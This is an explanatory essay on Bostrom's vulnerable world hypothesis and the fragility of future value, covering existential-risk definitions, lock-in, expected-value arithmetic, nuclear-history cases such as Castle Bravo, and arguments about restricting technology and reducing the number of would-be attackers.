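# The vulnerable world hypothesis and the fragility of future value

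## Two ways in which the future could depend on early mistakes

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point acquire powers that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has by then greatly changed how it polices individuals and governs itself as a whole. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced it in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). A related idea, the fragility of value, is that even a civilisation that survives could lose most of the worth its future might have had if its guiding values are slightly wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for this with artificial intelligence in mind in *Value is Fragile* (2009), and the philosopher William MacAskill developed a broader version in *Better Futures* (2025). Philosophers discuss both ideas mostly in connection with longtermism, the view that effects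 on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. If either idea is right, much of a civilisation's future depends on what it does early on, possibly before it understands the consequences.

Bostrom's opening case begins in September 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard read in the newspaper that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the hope of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and on the way thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb based on this reaction turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. Nine states had nuclear weapons when Bostrom wrote and, as far as anyone knows, no private group has ever had any. Bostrom imagines that the physics had been different, so that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a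 metal object and a battery.

Szilard would want to keep the discovery secret, but to persuade his colleagues to stop publishing he would have to tell them why, which spreads the secret further. Perhaps the American government believes him and closes every university physics department. The unemployed physicists then wonder what the danger was, and some of them figure it out, as do scientists in other countries. Before long any inventive science student can destroy a city. Hardly any of them would want to, but a few extortionists and nihilists are enough to cause a catastrophe. In the milder of Bostrom's two endings, people abandon the cities, and the authorities get rid of glass and electricity and enforce the ban with informants, police raids and summary executions. In the worse one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build a bomb. All this can happen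 without anyone being especially careless, because the discovery arrives before there is any way of living with it.

The future could also lose much of its value without a violent catastrophe. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in *Better Futures*, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live at any one time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody else. Bargaining has replaced war, and the Earth has been restored to a natural paradise. They then look for flaws that could spoil a similar world without its citizens noticing. One possible flaw is the treatment of digital beings, minds that run on computers, which might come to outnumber biological people many times over. If the law treated them as it treats software today, their owners could do what they liked with them. Even without much outright suffering, the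 digital beings might live far worse lives than they could have had, or it might be wrong to own them at all, however much they enjoyed their work.

The founders of this society might also build the ownership rule into institutions that nobody afterwards has both the power and the wish to change. The human citizens would be rich, peaceful and content. But if digital beings matter morally, most of the inhabitants who matter would be property for as long as the civilisation lasted. Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider the opposite mistake, in which a society gives digital beings full voting rights and they multiply so fast that they soon control the government. On a moral view that prizes distinctively human values, almost everything worthwhile could then disappear.

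### The terms

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or any other event that permanently destroys most of the value the future could have had. The loss must be permanent, so *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) counted a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade as horrible but not existential, since humanity could eventually recover from it. Extinction is the plainest example, but *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) added cases in which humanity stagnates for ever, and cases of "flawed realisation", in which it attains very advanced technology and then irreversibly wastes most of what it could have done with it. Bostrom imagines a future of highly capable machines that lack consciousness, with enormous wealth and, arguably, nobody there to enjoy it. By "humanity" he means intelligent life that originates on Earth, so it need not be a catastrophe if humans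 gradually turned themselves into some other worthwhile kind of creature.

For the vulnerable world hypothesis, Bostrom uses a lower threshold, civilisational devastation, which he defines as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than 50 per cent in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The easy bomb could therefore devastate civilisation without being an existential catastrophe, if the survivors eventually rebuilt. The contented society that owns its digital workers could be an existential catastrophe without any such devastation.

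The expected value of an uncertain prospect is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. On a scale where a future with no value scores 0 and the best feasible future scores 100, MacAskill supposes that civilisation has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe this century, but that the future it then gets will score only 10. The expected value is therefore 0.8 × 10 = 8. Removing the whole risk of catastrophe would raise it to 10, a gain of 2. Leaving the risk unchanged but making the surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80, a gain of 72, or thirty-six times as much. Even a modest improvement in the surviving future, from 10 to 12.5, would be worth as much as removing the risk.

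These results depend on the inputs. If the chance of survival is 50 per cent and a surviving future scores 80, the expected value is 40. Removing the risk would then add 40, while perfecting the future would add only 10.

Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to define numerical scores for whole futures. A future scores 10 if having it for certain is exactly as good as a one-in-ten chance of the best feasible future and a nine-in-ten chance of near-term extinction. They add that a gamble can be better in this sense and still be wrong to take, for instance because it imposes a huge risk on other people.

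Expected value also explains why writers in this field attend to very small probabilities. Bostrom supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. If each person lives about a century, that makes 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then save, in expectation, a hundred million of them. For simplicity, Bostrom assumes that a future life counts as much as a present one and that the value of lives adds up.

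Path dependence is the lasting influence of early events on later outcomes. Short-lived influences matter little for the far future. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill looks for effects that could easily not have happened, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifespan, and that should change estimates of how good the future will be.

Lock-in is path dependence so strong that an arrangement, or a set of values, becomes practically irreversible. It is surprisingly hard to define more precisely. Most people would want to call it lock-in if a dictator who never dies also never reforms the state, even though he could change his mind. MacAskill borrows a definition from Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out in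 the long run, and much less afterwards. Suppose ten constitutions each have an equal chance of being in force a million years from now, and that after a founding assembly votes, one of them has a 95 per cent chance. The vote was a lock-in event, even if the ordinary laws under that constitution go on changing every year. The definition does not specify how large the drop in uncertainty must be, so there is no sharp line between lock-in and other path dependence, as MacAskill accepts.

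### Four claims in one story

People confuse these ideas partly because the most familiar story in the field contains several of them. Yudkowsky describes a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which fills the universe with them. The story combines three things that could each happen without the others: an invention destroys the civilisation that made it, the goal that replaces human values is worthless, and nobody remains who could put things right.

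The claim that civilisation can be destroyed by its own inventions is about technology and politics. Its truth depends on which destructive technologies are easy to build, whether defences against them exist, how many people would use them, and whether anyone can stop those people. People who disagree about nearly everything in ethics can still debate the claim, because they agree that the deaths of a billion people would be terrible.

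The claim that good futures are a narrow target is partly a moral one. It depends on whether most decent-looking futures are nearly as good as the best, or whether nearly all of them fall far short. The entry on *Complexity of value* on the discussion forum LessWrong compares values to telephone numbers. Someone who gets nine digits out of ten right does not reach a person who is 90 per cent similar to the friend they were calling. Whether values behave this way depends on which values are correct or, for those who doubt that any are, on which values people would hold after careful reflection.

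Even if only a few possible futures are good, that would matter much less if civilisation could keep trying to reach one of them. The concern about early mistakes therefore also depends on a separate claim, that early choices persist. Someone might accept the first claim but expect the effects of today's decisions to fade within some thousands of years, in which case there is little anyone can do now about the quality of the far future. Someone else might expect lasting lock-in but not worry about it, because they think almost any free and prosperous society is good enough to keep. MacAskill observes that people who expect effects to fade often make an exception for extinction, which clearly does last.

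The remaining claim, about our own reasoning, is that a single overlooked argument can reverse our priorities. Bostrom once proposed, as a rule of thumb, that anyone acting out of impartial concern for humanity should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Guive Assadi, in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), apply the rule to a hypothetical choice. Forming a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction by bioterrorism this century from 1 per cent to zero, but it would also make civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at every later time. The rule favours the world government. Yet if a surviving future without the government is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without it and 95 with it. Considering the quality of the surviving future therefore reverses the recommendation without any change in the facts. A similar overlooked consideration could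 affect any of the other three claims, or show that all three were the wrong thing to worry about.

The vulnerability of civilisation and the fragility of value often appear together, but neither implies the other. Each cell of the table describes a logically possible world.

| | Value is fragile | Value is not fragile |
|---|---|---|
| **Civilisation is vulnerable** | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If strict policing prevents disaster, the society that survives may still settle on a moral error, such as owning digital beings, and lose most of its potential value. | Anyone can make the bomb. But almost any society that gets through the danger and becomes free and prosperous will come close to the best future it could have. |
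| **Civilisation is not vulnerable** | No discovery ever lets a few people, or a few governments, bring civilisation down. It grows rich and lives in peace for millions of years, with a moral error at its foundation that costs it most of its potential value. | No discovery threatens civilisation, and nearly every path open to it leads somewhere close to the best. Early mistakes cost time and comfort and little else. |

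Worlds in the top row may still escape devastation. A vulnerable world, in Bostrom's sense, is one where devastation is extremely likely by default, and its inhabitants may change that default. People who agree on every fact about a world should agree on its row, but they may put it in different columns if their moral views differ. For example, the peaceful society that owns its digital workers belongs in the left column only if those workers matter morally, or if something else about the arrangement is seriously wrong.

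Logically independent claims can still be loosely connected. MacAskill, following Trammell, suggests that a world that needs saving from extinction is more likely than others to be badly coordinated and poorly steered, so we should expect less of its future even if it is saved. Measures against catastrophe might also affect which values last. Neither connection would rule out any of the four cells, but either could make some more probable than others.

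### How the ideas developed

Both ideas appeared in Bostrom's 2002 paper in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. It sorted existential risks into "bangs", or sudden extinction; "crunches", in which human life goes on but never develops much further; "shrieks", in which an advanced civilisation arises but realises only a very narrow band of what is possible and desirable; and "whimpers", in which such a civilisation slowly loses the things people value. Yudkowsky published *Value is Fragile* in January 2009, near the end of a long series of posts on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, and remarked that the case for it relied on three-quarters of them. Bostrom's 2013 paper in *Global Policy* replaced the 2002 categories with a more formal classification. It also likened invention to drawing balls from an urn in which one ball might be fatal, and he later built *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*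 around that image. The text dates from 2018, and *Global Policy* published it in November 2019. The research organisation Forethought published MacAskill's *Better Futures* in August 2025, with Moorhouse as co-author of two of the essays. In January 2026 it published MacAskill and Assadi's paper, which disputes the rule of thumb that Bostrom proposed in 2013.

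## Bostrom's argument that some discovery would devastate civilisation by default

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is an idea, discovery or invention. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and the rest have been shades of grey (moderately harmful or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it, either invariably or by default. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than to careful or wise technology policy. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent what they have invented. If the urn contains a black ball and research continues, someone will eventually draw it.

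As far as Bostrom can tell, no civilisation has destroyed itself with its own inventions, although some local populations may have, such as the Easter Islanders who cut down their forests. Inventions made elsewhere have destroyed several societies, and European technology for ocean travel and conquest was something like a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania.

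Bostrom suggests several ways to make the urn metaphor more realistic. The urn should be long and narrow, since some inventions have to come before others, and we would not expect a society to have both jet planes and flint axes. Elastic bands connect some of the balls, so pulling on one drags others along. The balls might also differ in texture in ways that hint at their colour, since researchers can sometimes guess that a line of work is dangerous before they finish it. Many people are also reaching in at once, hoping for money, glory and citations, so no single person can decide to stop the search.

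### Why nobody could contain the easy bomb

In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, a nuclear bomb can be made from glass, metal and a battery. The authorities try several sensible measures, and each fails for a different reason.

Secrecy fails because everyone who knows the secret has to keep it. The real Szilard persuaded some physicists not to publish their work on fission, but others wanted to publish or thought openness sacred in science. Bostrom points out that if many people each have some independent chance of acting alone, the chance that at least one of them acts approaches certainty as their number grows. Suppose 200 physicists know how to make the bomb, and each has a 2 per cent chance of publishing. The chance that all stay silent is 0.98<sup>200</sup>, or less than 2 per cent. Someone who publishes may mean well. In the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* decided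 to publish secrets about the hydrogen bomb, despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy, and its writer Howard Morland argued that secrecy protected the nuclear establishment from scrutiny.

A ban on nuclear physics would be hard to pass, since the government could not explain it in public without revealing the secret. If it passed, careless or disgruntled employees at the remaining government laboratories would leak information, and spies would carry the secret abroad. In reality, the Soviet bomb came four years after the American one, and Bostrom notes that without help from spies it would have taken another year or two at most. The government's first response would probably not be a ban anyway. Szilard and Einstein's actual warning to Roosevelt led to the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb as fast as possible.

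The remaining option would be to control the materials. After a few cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support confiscating the materials, but civilisation can hardly do without metal. The authorities could ban glass production and seize batteries, but broken glass would still lie scattered around and some people would have hidden batteries beforehand. Even the collapse of civilisation would not end the danger permanently, because the survivors would remember how the bomb worked, and if their descendants forgot, they would rediscover it when they returned to nuclear physics.

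In *How civilization could destroy itself*, an on-stage conversation with Bostrom, the head of TED, Chris Anderson, objected that such a bomb was never possible, because a planet where nuclear explosions came easily would have been too unstable for life to evolve. Bostrom replied that some things, such as a stack of ten blocks, are easy to make on purpose but hardly ever arise by chance. The long history of life therefore rules out only the kinds of easy bomb that would have formed naturally. Physicists in the 1930s had to do the research to find out how hard the other kinds would be to make, and they could not have undone the discovery if one had turned out to be easy.

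### What the hypothesis states

Loosely, the vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom defines it more exactly as the claim that, if technological development continues, people will at some point attain "a set of capabilities" that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". Because the definition refers to a set, several inventions that are harmless separately could together make the world vulnerable.

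The semi-anarchic default condition is Bostrom's name for a world order with three features:

- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or a small group to break the law, even where more than 99 per cent of the population strongly disapproves of the act.
- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, particularly where vital national security interests are at stake.
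- **Diverse motives.** There are many actors, both people and states, and a good number of them pursue money, power, status or comfort. A few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" for the lack of any authority above states. Bostrom's term, the "semi-anarchic default condition", also covers a lack of control within them. Even well-run states that try hard to prevent murder fail to prevent some. Society can tolerate this because a murderer usually kills very few people, but it might not be able to tolerate it if each murderer could kill a million.

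The threshold for devastation is high by historical standards. Fifteen per cent of the world's population is now about 1.2 billion people, and is more than double the share killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. The economic threshold is just as high. By Bostrom's figures, the Great Depression cut world output by 15 per cent at most, and most of the loss was recovered within a few years.

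Bostrom sets the bar below extinction because he wants to know when staying in the semi-anarchic condition would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to leaving it, and a catastrophe far short of extinction would be enough. Even people who distrust government surveillance would presumably accept a lot more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region. Someone who values living in a sovereign state might still prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust.

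Bostrom also defines an existential-risk version, x-VWH, on which some level of technology leads by default to an existential catastrophe. This is mostly a stronger claim, because survivors can rebuild after devastation. But x-VWH could in theory be true even if the ordinary version is false, for instance if some invention allowed one regime to rule badly for ever without killing anyone or reducing GDP.

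A vulnerability can begin and end. In the "easy nukes" scenario, it begins when someone discovers the recipe for the bombs. It ends if people find an affordable way to stop the explosions from doing unacceptable damage, or if they lose the technology needed to make the bombs. If neither happens, the world stays vulnerable forever.

### Easy destruction (Type-1)

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability by how the devastation comes about. "Easy nukes" is his example of Type-1, in which some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The reasoning is close to simple multiplication:

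expected successful attacks = population × share motivated × share of those who are able × chance of success

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would attack regardless of the punishment. One in a million is about 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Suppose that half of them could make the bomb and that a quarter of the attempts succeed. We would then expect 8,000 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 1,000 successful attacks. If each killed a million people, a billion would die. That is slightly below Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of the population, but the loss of a thousand cities would probably cut world economic output by more than half.

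The figure of one in a million is a guess, and with bombs of this size the outcome depends heavily on it. At one in a hundred million, the same calculation gives ten attacks, which would be horrifying but would leave nearly every city standing. Bostrom expects a larger share because human character is so diverse. People might want to use the bomb out of ideological hatred, nihilism or revenge, as part of an extortion plot, because of delusions, or just to see what would happen. The share may also rise after the first attack, since everybody will then know that it can be done. The attackers need not cooperate or even know of one another. Hundreds of people acting separately could bomb hundreds of cities, which one person could not easily do without getting caught.

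A world's vulnerability depends on how much harm an attack does as well as how difficult it is. Bostrom compares two technologies that each require five semi-skilled people to work for a year. "Moderately easy nukes" gives them one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, while "moderately easy bio-doom" gives them a biological agent that can kill billions in a single release. Suppose that in both cases one team succeeds every two years on average. After ten years the first world has suffered about five small nuclear explosions. Bostrom thinks the great majority of cities could escape, so this world might not count as vulnerable. If the attempts are independent, the second world has a chance of e<sup>−5</sup>, or less than 1 per cent, of getting through the same ten years without a release. Bostrom expects civilisation to last only a few years there. He also notes that Al-Qaeda and the Japanese sect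 Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models cases like bio-doom with two main quantities. E is the number of entities that have, or could get, everything needed for a technology that ends civilisation, and P is the chance that such an entity triggers it for any reason, including by accident. If the chances are independent, the probability that nobody triggers it is (1 − P)<sup>E</sup>. With 8,000 entities that each have a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of triggering it, civilisation has about one chance in 3,000 of surviving the year. If even one entity is certain to act, civilisation ends whatever the others do. The model assumes that the technology never fails once triggered, which would be true of few real weapons. It treats a good defence as lowering E, because fewer people would then have the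 means to end civilisation.

### Incentives for the powerful (Type-2a)

In a Type-2a vulnerability, only a few powerful actors, usually states, have the destructive power, but they have incentives to use it. A handful of governments being able to launch a nuclear first strike is alarming if a government with ordinary motives has good reason to launch one, but it would not be if only one in a million actors would ever do so.

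The Cold War had some of these incentives. The United States and the Soviet Union together held more than 60,000 nuclear warheads by 1986, and in a crisis each had some reason to fire before the other could disarm it. Many strategists believe that a secure second strike, the ability to absorb an attack and still retaliate, kept this incentive in check. Both sides had a reasonably secure one by the mid-1960s, largely because of submarines, which an attacker could hardly hope to find and sink all at once. Keeping bombers in the air instead was expensive and made accidents more likely. Hardened silos could protect one side's missiles, but an arsenal large enough to assure retaliation this way might also be large enough to threaten the other side with a disarming first strike.

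Bostrom then imagines that submarines were easy to track, that one nuclear explosion could destroy other warheads over a much wider area, and that nobody could detect missile launches. Whoever struck first would survive fairly well, and the other side would be destroyed. *How vulnerable is the world?*, a shorter version of the argument that Bostrom and van der Merwe wrote for general readers, adds that the weapons are easy to hide, so neither side could verify a treaty to give them up.

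Fear alone could start such a war, even if neither side wanted to destroy the other. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a government rates peace at 0, being struck first at −100, and striking first at −10 because of the fallout and economic damage. If it thinks the rival will strike with probability *p*, waiting has an expected value of −100*p*, so striking first looks better whenever *p* is above 10 per cent. Each side also knows that the other is doing the same calculation, which gives both a reason to raise *p*. If the rival could retaliate, the government might rate striking first at −95 instead, and it would wait unless it was almost sure of an attack.

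The actual safeguard may have been weaker than people thought. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who recalled a period when American forces could identify and locate individual Soviet submarines. Bostrom also imagines technologies that would make aggression profitable. For instance, if automated manufacturing made raw materials far more valuable, states might again gain by conquest, and war could become more likely even where nobody feared a first strike.

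### Incentives for everyone (Type-2b)

In a Type-2b vulnerability, very many people each have a reason to do something slightly harmful, and the harm adds up to devastation, though no one needs the power to cause it alone. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming". When he wrote, typical forecasts were for 3 to 4.5 °C of warming by 2100 without significant action. He imagines a climate so sensitive that the same emissions would cause 15 or 20 °C of warming, in a world where fossil fuels are more plentiful, clean energy is more expensive, and geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, does not work. The warming might also stay hidden for decades and then arrive suddenly.

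Bostrom admits that complex life would probably have had trouble evolving on a planet this sensitive to carbon dioxide, since levels in the distant past were about ten times today's. A better candidate is a compound that hardly occurs in nature. Chlorofluorocarbons, which governments phased out because they damage the ozone layer, are also powerful greenhouse gases. Industry could have found uses for them on a far larger scale, and their dramatic effect on the climate would have shown up only later.

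To see how small the incentive could be, Bostrom imagines an action, available to almost everyone, that saves each person who takes it some fraction of their annual income. If half the world's population takes it, the combined harm devastates civilisation. Few people would do it for nothing, but Bostrom suspects that a saving of less than 1 per cent, or under 200 dollars for someone earning 20,000 dollars a year, would tempt half of humanity. Each person who acts is certain to receive the saving but contributes only about one part in four billion to the disaster.

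Bostrom's evidence is how little most people give to global charities, though he concedes that it may mislead. Many people think it worse to cause harm than to fail to prevent it, so they might give up more to avoid adding to a disaster than they would donate to stop one. But if people became altruistic enough to refuse a harmful technology unless it saved them 2 per cent of their income, rather than 1 per cent, they would gain protection only from technologies that save each user between 1 and 2 per cent. Bostrom answered "I wouldn't bet on it" when Anderson suggested that humanity would surely have acted if it faced ten degrees of warming.

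### Accidents (Type-0)

In a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology carries a hidden risk, and the people who first use it devastate civilisation by accident. The other types all require someone with a motive to take the harmful action. Bostrom draws his Type-0 examples from two episodes in the history of nuclear weapons.

In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the physicists working on the bomb, realised that a nuclear explosion would be hotter than anything in the Earth's history, and wondered whether it could start a fusion reaction that spread through the air or the oceans. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered calculations. They indicated that the atmosphere would not ignite, and it did not ignite in the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, physicists knew by the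 time of the test that ignition was impossible. The written report of 1946, which Bostrom quotes, left a little more doubt. It concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but that the complexity of the argument and its lack of a satisfactory experimental basis made further work "highly desirable".

The other episode is Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll in March 1954. Scientists had calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. They assumed that of the two lithium isotopes in the fuel, only lithium-6 would contribute to the reaction. Lithium-7 contributed as well, and the bomb produced 15 megatons, about a thousand times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* (2014) gives an estimate of 665 Marshall Islanders overexposed to radiation. Fallout also reached a Japanese fishing boat with 23 men on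 board, one of whom died of radiation poisoning.

Bostrom remarks that we were lucky the mistake was in the calculation of Castle Bravo's yield and not in the one about whether the atmosphere would ignite. The best estimate of the yield was badly wrong, but the people planning the test had allowed for that possibility in some of their precautions. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, a history published by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, write that the yield "was not a total surprise". For safety purposes, the designers had also calculated a maximum possible yield of about the size that occurred, and the head of the scientific group used a still larger figure to set the distances for aircraft. Kunkle and Ristvet add that fallout would have reached the inhabited atolls even if the bomb had performed as predicted. If the atmosphere could have ignited, such precautions would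 not have helped, because no distance would have been safe.

In the imagined disaster Bostrom calls "Castle Bravissimo", the atmosphere can ignite, this fact is as easy to miss as the role of lithium-7, and all life on Earth ends in 1945. He argues that the disaster does not quite qualify as Type-0, although it looks like a pure accident. Suppose the calculations had shown a 1 per cent chance of ignition, and ten more years of study would have settled the matter. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would presumably have wanted all of humanity to wait. But they would also have feared that Hitler would not, and might have gone ahead to keep Nazi Germany from being the only country with the bomb. Rivalry would then have caused the disaster as much as miscalculation did, making it a Type-2a vulnerability in which the harm is a risk imposed on everyone. Bostrom suggests that a race to build superintelligent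 machines could have the same structure if the leading developer had to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless.

Fear of a rival can have this effect even after the rival has dropped out. Inside Science reports that Germany had mostly given up on a bomb by 1942, largely for logistical reasons.

Bostrom counts a case as truly Type-0 only if the main actors wrongly believed that the benefits outweighed the costs, and so would have gone ahead even if they had been perfectly coordinated. His clearer example is "surprising strangelets", in which a particle accelerator experiment starts a process that turns ordinary matter into an exotic form called strange matter and destroys the planet. Physicists have taken such ideas seriously enough to check them. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, which Bostrom wrote with the physicist Max Tegmark, notes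 that fears about the heavy ion collider at Brookhaven in the United States led to a detailed technical report on strangelets, black holes that swallow the Earth, and a change in the vacuum that would spread at the speed of light.

Analysts regard the chance of such an outcome as negligible, and Bostrom agrees that it would be very surprising, but he worries that the analysis could contain a mistake. Suppose the calculated risk is one in a billion, but one analysis in a thousand has a serious flaw, and in those cases the true risk is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error. Independent checks of the reasoning might change this estimate, but calculating the one in a billion more precisely would barely affect it.

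### What Bostrom does not claim

Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, and adds only that it seems unreasonable, on the available evidence, "to be at all confident" that it is false. His examples show that physics could have been more dangerous, and that nobody in the 1930s had a plan for that. But imagined black balls are not evidence of how many real ones there are, so the examples give no probability for the hypothesis. On stage with Anderson, Bostrom went slightly further and said that "there might well be various black balls in the urn". He added that there might also be golden balls, which would help protect us against the black ones, and that he did not know in which order they would come out.

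Anderson also objected that the urn makes the future look settled, as if the fatal ball were either there or not, whatever people decide. Bostrom accepted a weak form of technological determinism, in which people who keep inventing will eventually draw every ball. But they still choose how to use what they draw, and his argument assumes rather little about those choices, for example that among millions of people with the power to destroy a city, some would use it.

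The hypothesis also doesn't imply that civilisation is doomed, since people might leave the semi-anarchic default condition in time. Bostrom calls a world stabilised against a vulnerability if it has left that condition in a way that prevents the vulnerability from causing a catastrophe. A stabilised world could keep inventing safely even if the hypothesis were true. The changes needed depend on the danger. A treaty that reliably stopped governments from launching a first strike would not stop a lone student from making a weapon with a battery and a piece of glass, and perfect policing inside every country would not stop a government from striking first. Bostrom thinks general protection would require both far more effective policing and far stronger global governance.

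## Bostrom's case for preventive policing and global governance

Bostrom arrives at policing and global governance largely by elimination. Someone who wants to stabilise a vulnerable world can try to restrict technology or to change one of the three features of the semi-anarchic default condition: the diversity of people's motives, the limits on policing, or the limits on global governance. He thinks restricting technology and changing motives are both worth attempting but offer at most partial protection.

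### Restricting technology

A general halt to technological development is the easiest option to rule out. Bostrom counts scientific ideas, institutional designs and even ideologies as technology, so people would have to stop inventing things almost everywhere. Even if they managed it, humanity would stagnate permanently, which he regards as itself an existential catastrophe.

Giving up particular lines of research makes more sense. Laser isotope separation, for example, is a way of enriching uranium, and any enrichment method that needs less energy or a smaller plant makes it easier for more countries to build a bomb. Bostrom doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear power would make up for that. He would also avoid work on biological weapons and on kinds of geoengineering that would let one person change the Earth's climate.

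The general policy is differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, such as better monitoring of disease outbreaks. Bostrom proposed it in 2002 as an alternative to slowing technological progress as a whole, according to the EA Forum's *Differential progress*. Even someone who thinks people will eventually invent everything they can may accept the policy, because the order of invention still matters. If an easily made pathogen arrives five years before its vaccine, and each year in between carries a 10 per cent risk of a release, the chance of a disaster is about 41 per cent. Shortening the gap to one year reduces it to 10 per cent.

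Scientists sometimes defend dangerous work by saying that somebody else would do it anyway. Bostrom replies that a scientist's work nearly always affects when a discovery arrives, and that if it didn't, it would be a waste of money. Even a month's delay could matter if the world is at risk in every month before a defence exists.

Differential development makes sense only in the more realistic version of the urn, where a ball's texture hints at its colour. In the simplest version, every colour is a complete surprise, so nobody could know which balls to leave for later. Some balls are also joined by elastic bands, so drawing a harmless-looking one may pull out a black one. For this reason, Bostrom advises people to think twice before speeding up the development of DNA synthesis machines, which have many good uses but could also make it much easier to build a pathogen.

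The policy can only be as good as these clues. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a reply to Bostrom, the astronomer Ćirković complains that Bostrom treats invention as essentially random and hardly discusses technology policy. He wants researchers to look into the urn by mapping the space of possible technologies, like the "tech trees" in strategy games that show which inventions lead to which. A good mechanic uses a similar rough map to deal with a car's tens of thousands of parts, knowing what the groups of parts do and which of them tend to fail, even when the owner may think a breakdown is hopeless.

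Ćirković accepts that a critic might call the space of technologies too complex to map. He replies that other confident predictions have turned out wrong, such as Auguste Comte's claim that nobody would ever know what distant stars are made of. These examples are a reason to distrust claims of impossibility, but they don't show that anyone can map the space of technologies. The mechanic also learned from cars that had already broken down, whereas nobody has yet seen a black-ball technology destroy a civilisation.

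Even with perfect foresight about future technologies, differential development mainly delays the danger. Bostrom points out that it does not solve the problem if a defence is much harder to invent than the weapon, or if attackers keep the advantage however advanced technology becomes.

### Changing motives

Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the danger from easy weapons (Type-1) by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to reach his threshold of about 1.2 billion deaths. If a new technology lets an average person kill at least a million people, the number each person could kill may be about equally likely to be a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive. The number of attackers needed would then be 1,200, 120, 12, two or one, respectively.

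This is a log-uniform distribution, in which every tenfold range is as likely as any other. Call the number of attackers needed *N* and the number available *R*. Devastation follows if *N* is no larger than *R*, so halving *R* saves civilisation only if *N* lies between *R*/2 and *R*. On a logarithmic scale that interval has a width of log<sub>10</sub>(2), or about 0.30. If the possible values of *N* run up to *R* and cover *k* orders of magnitude, then:

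share of the risk removed = log<sub>10</sub>(2) / *k* ≈ 0.30 / *k*

Halving the number of attackers removes 10 per cent of the risk if *N*, the number of attackers needed, could span three orders of magnitude, and 5 per cent if it could span six. Suppose that there are again 8,000 attackers, and that *N* could be anything from 1 to 8,000. This range covers 3.9 orders of magnitude, so halving the number of attackers removes about 8 per cent of the risk. Even stopping nine attackers in ten removes only about 26 per cent, because the remaining 800 would still be enough in most cases.

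The result depends on how little we know about *N*. If we knew that the next black ball would take at least 5,000 attackers to devastate civilisation, then cutting the residual from 8,000 to 4,000 would prevent the disaster. But if one attacker is enough, the residual has to fall to zero, and Bostrom doubts that anything short of re-engineering human nature worldwide could achieve that.

Ćirković is more hopeful about reducing the residual. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of it, and calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A fictional example can suggest how people come to hate humanity, but it isn't evidence of how many do so for this reason. On Bostrom's assumptions, even if totalitarianism accounted for half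 of the residual, ending its influence would remove only 5 or 10 per cent of the Type-1 risk. There could be many other reasons to oppose totalitarianism.

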